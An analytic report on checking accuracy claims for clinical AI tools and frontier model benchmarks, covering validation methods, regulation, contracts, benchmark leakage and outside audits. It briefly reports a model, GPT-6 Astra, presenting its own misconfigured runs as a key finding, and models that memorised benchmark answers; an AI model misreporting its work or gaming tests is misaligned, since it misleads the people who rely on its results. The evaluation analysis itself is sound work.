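In the table below, "yes" marks a check that would probably have exposed the main problem by itself, and "partly" marks one that would have raised a doubt without settling it. The entries are judgements based on what later testing found.

| Check | Watson for Oncology | Babylon | Google eye screening | Epic sepsis, first version | Pieces | AI Consult | ChatGPT Health |
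|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation on real patients | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no | partly |
| Agreed reference standard | yes | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Removal of leaked information | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Full denominator | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| Interval on the error rate | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | partly |
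| Silent evaluation | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Realistic user test | no | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Trial with patient outcomes | partly | partly | no | no | no | yes | partly |

The next table gives the cheapest check that would have worked for each product.

| Product | Check | Earliest time | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Blinded specialists compare its advice with past patients' treatment | Before the first sale | IBM, or a hospital with several oncologists |
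| Babylon | An interval around 27 correct answers out of 36 | Before the June 2018 announcement | Babylon, or any reader of its paper |
| Google eye screening | A count of rejected photographs in an ordinary week | Before the 2018 launch | Google, with one or two Thai clinics |
| Epic sepsis, first version | Accuracy of scores produced before the first treatment order | Before the 2018 release | Epic, or later any customer with a data analyst |
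| Pieces | An interval on the rate, with the number of summaries physicians had read | Before the first advertised rate in 2023 | Pieces, or a customer who asked |
| AI Consult | A randomised trial large enough to detect a modest benefit | Once the clinics had a working tool | Outside researchers with a large grant |
| ChatGPT Health | Ordinary people describe many different emergencies to it | Before the January 2026 launch | OpenAI; outsiders only after the launch |

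Silent evaluation has the most "yes" entries, but covering all seven products takes at least four checks. Only a trial could show whether AI Consult made patients healthier, and only a test with ordinary users could show how ChatGPT Health responds to a badly described emergency. Neither would have revealed how few summaries Pieces' figure was based on. Watson and the Epic alert needed a test on real patients' records.

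Software can pass external validation and still fail in a clinic, as Google's did. It had passed a test on Thai photographs, but all of them were readable, so the test didn't measure how often the software would reject a photograph. A clinic could have found the problem in a morning or two by trying the software on its own photographs. If it had rejected 20 of 100, the true rejection rate would have been between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that the referral rule needed changing.

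The leakage check on Epic's first model would also have taken little work. The record already contained the times of doctors' orders, so a tester only had to discard every score produced after the first order. A randomised trial would have been a worse way to find this fault, even though trials rank highest as evidence. The one randomised study of that version had favourable results, so a hospital that relied on it alone would not have known that the accuracy figure was wrong.

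Unlike most developers of symptom checkers, Babylon also ran a medical practice. It could have asked patients to type their symptoms into the chatbot before a video appointment, hidden the chatbot's advice, and compared that advice with the doctor's conclusion. OpenAI could have run its new product on some of the health questions people were already asking ChatGPT, with their consent and without showing them the new product's answers. Physicians could have judged whether the advice was urgent enough, but OpenAI would usually not have known who turned out to be ill.

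Confidence intervals take little work to calculate, and critics need them as much as vendors do. The 52% under-triage figure for ChatGPT Health came from a small number of invented patients, and an interval that accounted for this would have been too wide to support a headline.

### What the reporting guidelines would have forced into the open

Medical researchers have checklists of what a paper must report, and many journals ask authors to follow them. Four of these checklists apply to the kinds of study in these cases.

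TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. It requires them to define the outcome and how it was assessed, define every input and when it was measured, justify the sample size, and report performance with confidence intervals. A paper on Epic's first sepsis model would have had to disclose that billing codes decided who had sepsis, that a clinician's first action set the starting time, and that antibiotic orders were among the inputs. From those three facts, an expert could have suspected leakage without seeing any patient records. TRIPOD+AI also requires an explanation of how users should handle poor or missing inputs, which for Google's software means unreadable photographs.

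Both recent tests of Epic's second model followed TRIPOD+AI. Dutta and colleagues report how they calculated the minimum sample size, that nobody changed the model version during the study, and that they read 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries were finding the right people. Reporting these details doesn't guarantee a good result, but it lets another hospital judge whether the result is likely to apply to its own patients.

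DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care. It requires reports to describe the users, how the software fits into their work, how often they follow its advice, any errors and malfunctions, and any changes made during the study. Google's researchers published a similar account of the Thai clinics. A DECIDE-AI report on Watson for Oncology would have had to include the time nurses spent typing in cases and the recommendations doctors rejected.

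CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must report the software version, how they obtained and selected the inputs, how they handled poor-quality ones, and how the output contributed to decisions. They must also report an analysis of performance errors or explain why they did none. The error analysis matters for a trial like the one in Kenya, where an average result for all patients could hide some harmful advice.

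TRIPOD-LLM (2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to large language models. It calls for studies to report the model's name and version, the prompts and settings, how people graded the output, and how far the graders agreed. If Pieces had published its method in this form, readers would have known what it counted as severe hallucinations and who had looked for them.

All four guidelines apply only to papers, so a company that publishes none doesn't break them. Epic gave its AUROC in a document for customers, Pieces put its error rate in press releases, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with an announcement that contained no accuracy figure. The guidelines also came too late for the four oldest claims, although the original TRIPOD checklist dates from 2015.

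A thorough paper may not help buyers who see only the advertising. Babylon's press release, for example, left out the least favourable safety ratings and the warning about weighted accuracy, both of which were in its paper. A hospital can avoid this problem by asking a vendor to complete the relevant checklist before signing a contract, even if the vendor doesn't plan to publish.

### Where the FDA draws the line

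In the United States, what a vendor must prove before selling depends mainly on whether its software is legally a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
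- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Google's software reads images, so it is a device. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so ChatGPT Health doesn't qualify. But software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT Health is not for either.

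Watson for Oncology may not have been exempt from FDA device regulation, even though it worked from records and advised doctors. Its supporting articles came from a separate search, so a doctor who read them was not reviewing the basis for the recommendation. Epic's sepsis score may not be exempt either, because a doctor who sees a score of 7 can't easily retrace how it was calculated. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarms among its examples of device functions, but the agency didn't authorise its first AI tool for sepsis until April 2024, when hospitals had been using Epic's for about six years.

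The 2026 guidance relaxes the FDA's policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency will not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made its changes without seeking public comment and that the text never specifically mentions AI. A day later, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* treats as part of a significant shift. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), however, argues that the decision support guidance is not a fundamental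 change, because most of the existing policy survives.

Covington is probably right about the text. The exemption matters more to a hospital than the revision does, because vendors can sell exempt software without showing the FDA any evidence that it is accurate.

### The American label and its removal

A separate rule used to fill some of this gap. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified systems, according to the National Law Review.

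From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the developer, funding source, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language. Users were also entitled to know how the developer had validated the tool and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary for health systems.

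ONC has now abolished the source attribute requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October, and its main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, including monitoring them for declining performance, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had originally wanted to drop, but made no similar concession on the source attributes.

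The agency argues that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. In its proposal, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

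ONC is probably right about doctors at the bedside, but they were never the label's most useful readers. Nonalgorithmic argues that the label served the people who buy and oversee software, who could read it before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's figures with their own. The argument that the FDA will look after safety is also weak for tools exempt from FDA review.

It is unclear how much protection hospitals have lost. The requirement lasted two years and covered only tools supplied with certified record systems, so it would not have applied to Babylon or ChatGPT Health. It could have helped with Epic's first sepsis model if it had existed in 2018, but a developer can accurately describe a validation that used a definition of sepsis that makes the model look better.

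### The European duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the American label did. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Makers must manage risks, test on data that adequately represents the intended patients, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy levels and how they were measured. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, which for an eye-screening tool should include a badly lit room.

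These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted binds them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. Once the duties apply, the instructions will go to customers, so outside researchers may still have trouble getting the figures.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

With the American label gone, a hospital can write the same requirements into its purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends listing the 31 attributes there and requiring them again with every model update. The buyer can then enforce these terms, whereas the kind of consumer law Texas used against Pieces usually comes into play after the software is in use. A careful contract would require more than disclosure, since disclosure doesn't test the software.

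The first contract term to ask for is a silent trial on the hospital's own patients before full payment is due. The contract should fix the reference standard, the patients who count and the cut-off for predictions in advance, because each can change the result. When Dutta and colleagues measured how well Epic's second model predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same software would therefore meet a promise of "at least 0.80" in the first two settings but miss it in intensive care.

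A right to publish the results, good or bad, would help other buyers more than the hospital itself. US law already stops makers of certified record systems from forbidding customers to discuss topics such as usability and security, and HTI-5 does not change that condition. A contract should still explicitly cover accuracy results, and a buyer of uncertified software needs the clause more.

Checking how an AI system performs can depend on access to records. The public has approval figures for Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the documents. In the pilot, a company decides whether a treatment qualifies for payment before the patient gets it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved 58%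 of the requests that the AI had not. This isn't an error rate, because the AI may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person.

Vendors should give hospitals enough notice of a version change to run the old and new versions side by side. At all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, Epic's old model kept producing hidden scores after the new one took over the alerts, so they could compare the two on the same patients. Vendors should also have to tell customers when independent tests have found a serious fault in a version those customers still use. In May 2025, nearly four years after the Michigan study, 125 organisations were running Epic's first sepsis model and 78 were running the second.

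The last term is a condition for switching the software off, and it is easy to write badly. Suppose the vendor promises that 20% of alerts will be correct, and the hospital gets 50 alerts a month. It would expect 10 correct alerts on average. If the contract says to switch off after any month with five or fewer, then software that performs exactly as promised has a 4.8% chance of failing each month. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is

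1 − (1 − 0.048)¹² = 45%

The hospital would switch off working software almost every other year. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces the chance to about 2% a year, but it also delays the response to a real problem. If the share of correct alerts fell to 10%, the hospital would catch it after 1.6 months on average under the one-month rule and after about 4.3 months under the two-month rule. The right choice depends on how much harm a bad alert does. For software that could recommend a dangerous drug, the contract should also let the hospital stop using it immediately after one serious error.

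Some buyers can't negotiate any of this. A small clinic has little leverage over the company that supplies its entire record system, and a person who opens ChatGPT Health can only accept its terms or not use it.

### What the checks cost

Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. One reason is that validation requires staff to define the outcome in a form a computer can apply and check that the queries work. Mass General Brigham has a digital health department to do this, but a rural hospital may have one person responsible for all its software.

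Small hospitals also see too few cases for a precise result. Two of the nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study were critical access hospitals, the US category for small, mostly rural ones. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, but only 31 patients with sepsis under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The AUROC was 0.89 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.94). An interval a third as wide would require nine times as many cases, which would take about four years to collect, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

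However, a test doesn't have to be precise to catch a large failure. When patients without the disease greatly outnumber those with it, a common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC is

standard error ≈ √[(2A² / (1 + A) − A²) / n]

where A is the AUROC and n is the number of patients with the disease. For Epic's first model at Michigan, A was 0.63. With only 100 sepsis cases, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the 95% interval about 0.57 to 0.69. Epic had claimed at least 0.76. If anything, the formula is cautious, since it gives a wider interval for the 31 rural cases than the published one. Michigan's hospital had 2,552 cases in less than 11 months, so about two weeks of patients would have been enough.

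Using a model without testing it can also waste staff time. During the Michigan study, the model flagged 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis. Spending five minutes on each would have taken staff about 510 hours.

Small hospitals could pool their results. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues each ran the same analysis on their own data and compared the results without exchanging patient records. A group of rural hospitals could do the same and reach 100 cases in months instead of years. The average would hide differences between hospitals, which were large for every Epic model tested several times, but it would still show whether the vendor's figure was badly wrong for hospitals of that type. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has introduced an AI certification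 that it says is designed for small rural clinics as well as large systems. Certification may improve how a clinic manages its software, but it can't give the clinic enough cases to check the vendor's figure.

HTI-5 is supposed to save $1.55 billion over the long term, mostly by reducing developers' compliance work, and the source attributes account for an unknown part of that. Some of the saving will become a cost to hospitals. If each of the 95 organisations using Epic's second sepsis model needed an analyst for three months to reconstruct facts that Epic already has and could have put on a label, the work would total nearly 24 analyst-years. Hospitals would need to test accuracy locally even with a label, because no vendor can measure in advance how its software will perform at a hospital it has never seen.

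Trials are the hardest check to justify. A trial large enough to detect a modest benefit from AI Consult would have taken about three years at the same clinics. Demanding one for every product makes little sense, particularly for software that only drafts a note for a doctor to check. A hospital can reasonably buy such a tool based on a good local test, as long as the vendor claims only that it saves time or reduces errors. A vendor that claims its product saves lives should have a trial to support that claim.

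## Applying the lessons to claims about frontier models

A hospital can test a sepsis alert on its own patients because the alert has one job, whereas frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have thousands. Their makers advertise them mostly with scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. These scores share some faults with the accuracy figures for clinical products, and some of the same checks expose them. Other checks don't apply to frontier models, but a few claims about these models are easier to verify than claims about clinical products.

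### Leaked answers and faulty marking

From August 2024 to early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of a model's programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from problem reports in 12 open-source software projects. A model gets the report and the unrepaired code, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests run without errors. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

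One problem is that the models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects and their repairs are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human programmers' repair or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number.

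This resembles the label leakage in Epic's first sepsis model, and part of it is just as easy to remove. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research institute deletes each project's later history from the test environment and blocks internet access, so a model can't look up the repair. But what a model memorised in training is hard to delete, so it is safer to use new tasks or tasks that stay private.

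OpenAI's other reason was that the tests marked correct answers as wrong. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

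Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote sound code without prior exposure to the answers might therefore not score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included information about a later release of the software, which contained the unmentioned detail.

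Bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it. The two also interact, because a model that has memorized the answer can pass a test that a model working out its own solution would fail, so nobody can correct the published scores by adding or subtracting a few points. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, but even if every other task were sound, the overall rate would be above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

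OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, since the first undermined a test it had created and the second a test it had recommended. But it would have been better to audit SWE-Bench Pro before recommending it.

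Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule to that effect: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is probably the most useful to a buyer. If a model does much worse on the clean tasks, and those tasks aren't harder, part of its main score probably comes from memorization.

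The clinical lesson about conditions of use also matters a lot for frontier models. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits in its test set-up in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. The denominator matters much less here than it did in the Thai eye clinics, where Google's software rejected photographs of patients who were more likely to have something wrong with their eyes. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI left out its 16 tasks because they didn't run reliably on its computers, which has little to do with a model's ability. For one model that Epoch AI checked, leaving them out changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

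### From the benchmark to the job

Software maintainers may reject code that passes automated tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in the SWE-bench coding benchmark to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. Their three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the result might differ for the other nine projects.

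Epoch AI moved further from benchmarks by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Staff would have sent every piece of work back for revision if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job.

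One of the errors resembles a problem seen in the Thai clinics. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Three weeks later the institute published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A company that chose between them by the index would have expected similar performance. Hospitals that judge Epic's second sepsis model by its AUROC alone could make a similar mistake.

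The finding that "none met the standard" needs a qualification. After Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on the first try most of the time, Hong and colleagues removed the basic chart-making task from the test, and the institute now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models have mastered, the finding applies only to the remaining tasks, not to all of the institute's work. Such a test is sensible for tracking progress, but it gives a poor estimate of how much of a job a model can do today.

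Models rank differently on other tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be worth the most money, and left out government and real estate. Lee reports a similar split on benchmarks in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on programming alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

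The clinical comparison does not hold here, because a sepsis model has an obvious population for external validation, the patients of the hospital that will use it, while a general-purpose model has no single population of users or tasks. No test can therefore establish how good a general-purpose model is overall, and two honest testers can rank the same models differently.

A buyer can still test models on its own cases, as a hospital does. A law firm could give two models 50 of last year's assignments and have its partners grade the work without knowing which model produced it. The result would apply only to that firm, but the firm is buying only for itself. Such tests are also fast enough to keep up with new versions, as Epoch AI's two rounds show. The trial of AI Consult in Kenya took so long that its model was out of date before the results appeared.

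### More code and better models

The clinical distinction between process measures and patient outcomes has a close equivalent in claims about how much AI speeds up AI research. Four figures for Anthropic describe the effect of AI on its work, or changes that AI may have caused:

| What it measures | Increase | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic, for spring 2026 against 2021 to 2024 |
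| A researcher's total output, from coding tools alone | more than 2 times | An estimate by one METR researcher |
| The speed of researchers' work | about 12 times | Informal reports by Anthropic staff |
| The rate at which models improve | about 1.9 times | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

The first two figures come from Kwa (2026), who points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of it. The estimate also depends on new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions.

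The last two figures look inconsistent, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be right. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each accounts for half of the usual progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must improve s times as fast, where

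0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × s = 2

so s = 3. Better methods in turn need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 3, which is 9 times. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because each further improvement is harder to find. A company could therefore truthfully advertise "12 times" while its models improved at only twice the old rate.

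Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and reports by staff are weak support for it. Three months before the METR team went to Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed a company risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic's staff also know that they are using AI, whereas AI Consult's raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

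### Evidence that outsiders can read but not publish

The 1.9 figure comes from an unusually close outside assessment. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

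The 95% interval for the estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier models were more capable than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

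METR also thinks AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers have to take this on trust because Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Because Anthropic could limit what METR reported, the assessment was not fully independent by the standard applied to clinical products.

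However, METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it, whereas Britain's medical device regulator couldn't even tell David Watkins whether it was investigating Babylon.

The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

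The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty, just as Babylon's press release had left out the warning about weighted accuracy. This omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

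Clinical vendors mostly overstated what their products could do. A frontier developer may also have reasons to understate a model's dangerous abilities, because a high estimate can trigger costly safeguards or new laws. Outside testers therefore have to look for both kinds of error.

METR can do this work only with the companies' consent. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at four of these companies. METR's reliance on the companies is a reason for caution, though its reviews of Anthropic's reports have been critical enough to suggest that it hasn't held back much criticism.

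### Claims that are easier to check

Some claims about frontier models can be checked without a sample of users. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal proof that a computer can check step by step. Anyone can rerun the check and get the same result, without a panel of specialists or a confidence interval. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, much as a doctor has to confirm that a billing code means sepsis, but the mathematician only has to do this once.

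A checked proof shows that the model solved that problem, but not how often it solves problems like it. To estimate that, readers again need the denominator, which here is the number of problems the model was given. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) describes how OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in October and withdrew three within a day, because a sign error in one had spread to two proofs that depended on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, a success rate of about 9%. This is an extraordinary result for research mathematics, but a reader who saw only the 722 papers could not have calculated the rate.

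Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

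The Manipal study of Watson for Oncology also let experts reconsider their answers, apparently in the same one-sided way. The objection is much weaker for the physics problems. A program that lists several treatments can match an expert's choice by luck, but the physics answers were mostly numbers that nobody could guess. If a model and an expert separately arrive at the same number, both are almost certainly right, unless the expert used AI to find it. Chandra and colleagues say that some experts had used AI for assistance.

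The researchers ran each model only once, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 problems right, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%. They also limit their claim to calculations with a definite answer. In their experience, models are still poor at choosing worthwhile problems or changing direction when one proves too hard, so GPT-6 Astra's score isn't evidence that it can do all of a physicist's work.

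Frontier models are easiest to judge in mathematics and programming, where a machine can mark much of the work, and hardest to judge in jobs such as designing a clear chart. The clinical cases offer little that compares with machine marking; a blood culture or a tissue sample comes closest, but someone still has to decide which patients to test. A developer that advertises its model's scores in mathematics and programming may leave buyers with too high an opinion of the model's work in jobs that are harder to judge.

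### One claim in checkable form

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave results "in latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0", a test of how well models operate a computer. The new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. This is better than many launch claims because it names the test and the comparison model and gives both scores. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which includes the claim that testers found it communicates more clearly than earlier models. Readers can't assess that claim well without knowing who the testers were or what they compared.

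The table sets out what OpenAI's sentence tells a reader and what a tester would need besides.

| Part of the claim | In the sentence | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task population | OSWorld 2.0 | The number of tasks, any left out, and the jobs they represent |
| Comparator | GPT-5.6 Sol | Identical settings for both models, and a competent person's score and time |
| Scoring | A percentage | Whether half-finished tasks earn credit, and the results of any audit |
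| Version | Two model names | The exact version and effort setting of each model, and the date |
| Tools allowed | Not stated | Screen-control software, internet access and spending limits |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | An interval for the difference, over several runs |
| Who repeated it | Not stated | The outside group and its result, or a statement that nobody has |

A checkable version might read as follows, with letters for the facts that OpenAI would have to fill in:

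> GPT-6 Astra (version V) scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol (version W) scored 65.7% on all N tasks of OSWorld 2.0, marked by rule R. The difference of 6.9 points has a 95% interval of L to U over K runs. Both models used tools T at effort setting E. The average time per task, estimated by simulation method M, was about 40 minutes for Astra and 75 minutes for Sol. A competent office worker scores H in P minutes. Group G repeated the test on date D and found a difference of X points.

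The number of tasks could decide whether the claim means anything. If the two scores are shares of N tasks completed, and each model had faced its own random set, the margin of error on the difference would be about

1.96 × √[(0.726 × 0.274 + 0.657 × 0.343) / N]

With 100 tasks the margin is 13 points, nearly twice the difference. It takes about 340 tasks to bring the margin down to 6.9 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows it, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The word "simulations" suggests that OpenAI calculated the times rather than measuring them in an office, where a slow website or a login screen would add minutes to both.

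Readers can easily overlook whether models were tested under identical settings. The software company MindStudio objects to another chart from the same launch, in which GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI tested the model with software that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next, but the older models on the chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Using the software may well be fair, since OpenAI's products normally preserve reasoning too. But part of the gap on the chart may come from the software, and a reader can't tell how much. The format tests that followed the study of ChatGPT Health showed how much such conditions can change a result.

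### Which audits the law will require

Three American states have passed laws aimed at large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit severe risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

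These laws are about safety, so the auditors will probably check whether a developer has followed its own framework, which would involve checking some capability claims. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so an auditor would have good reason to ask how the company arrived at "not yet by a factor of 2". Benchmark scores could matter too, since OpenAI says it uses measurements of its models' abilities in decisions under its safety framework, and that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

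But a company that exaggerates how well its model fills in forms may not have broken a safety framework. Consumer law like that used by Texas against Pieces is still the likelier remedy for such claims. An annual audit would also be slow. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within a few months of each other, so an auditor may often be checking claims about a model that customers have stopped using.

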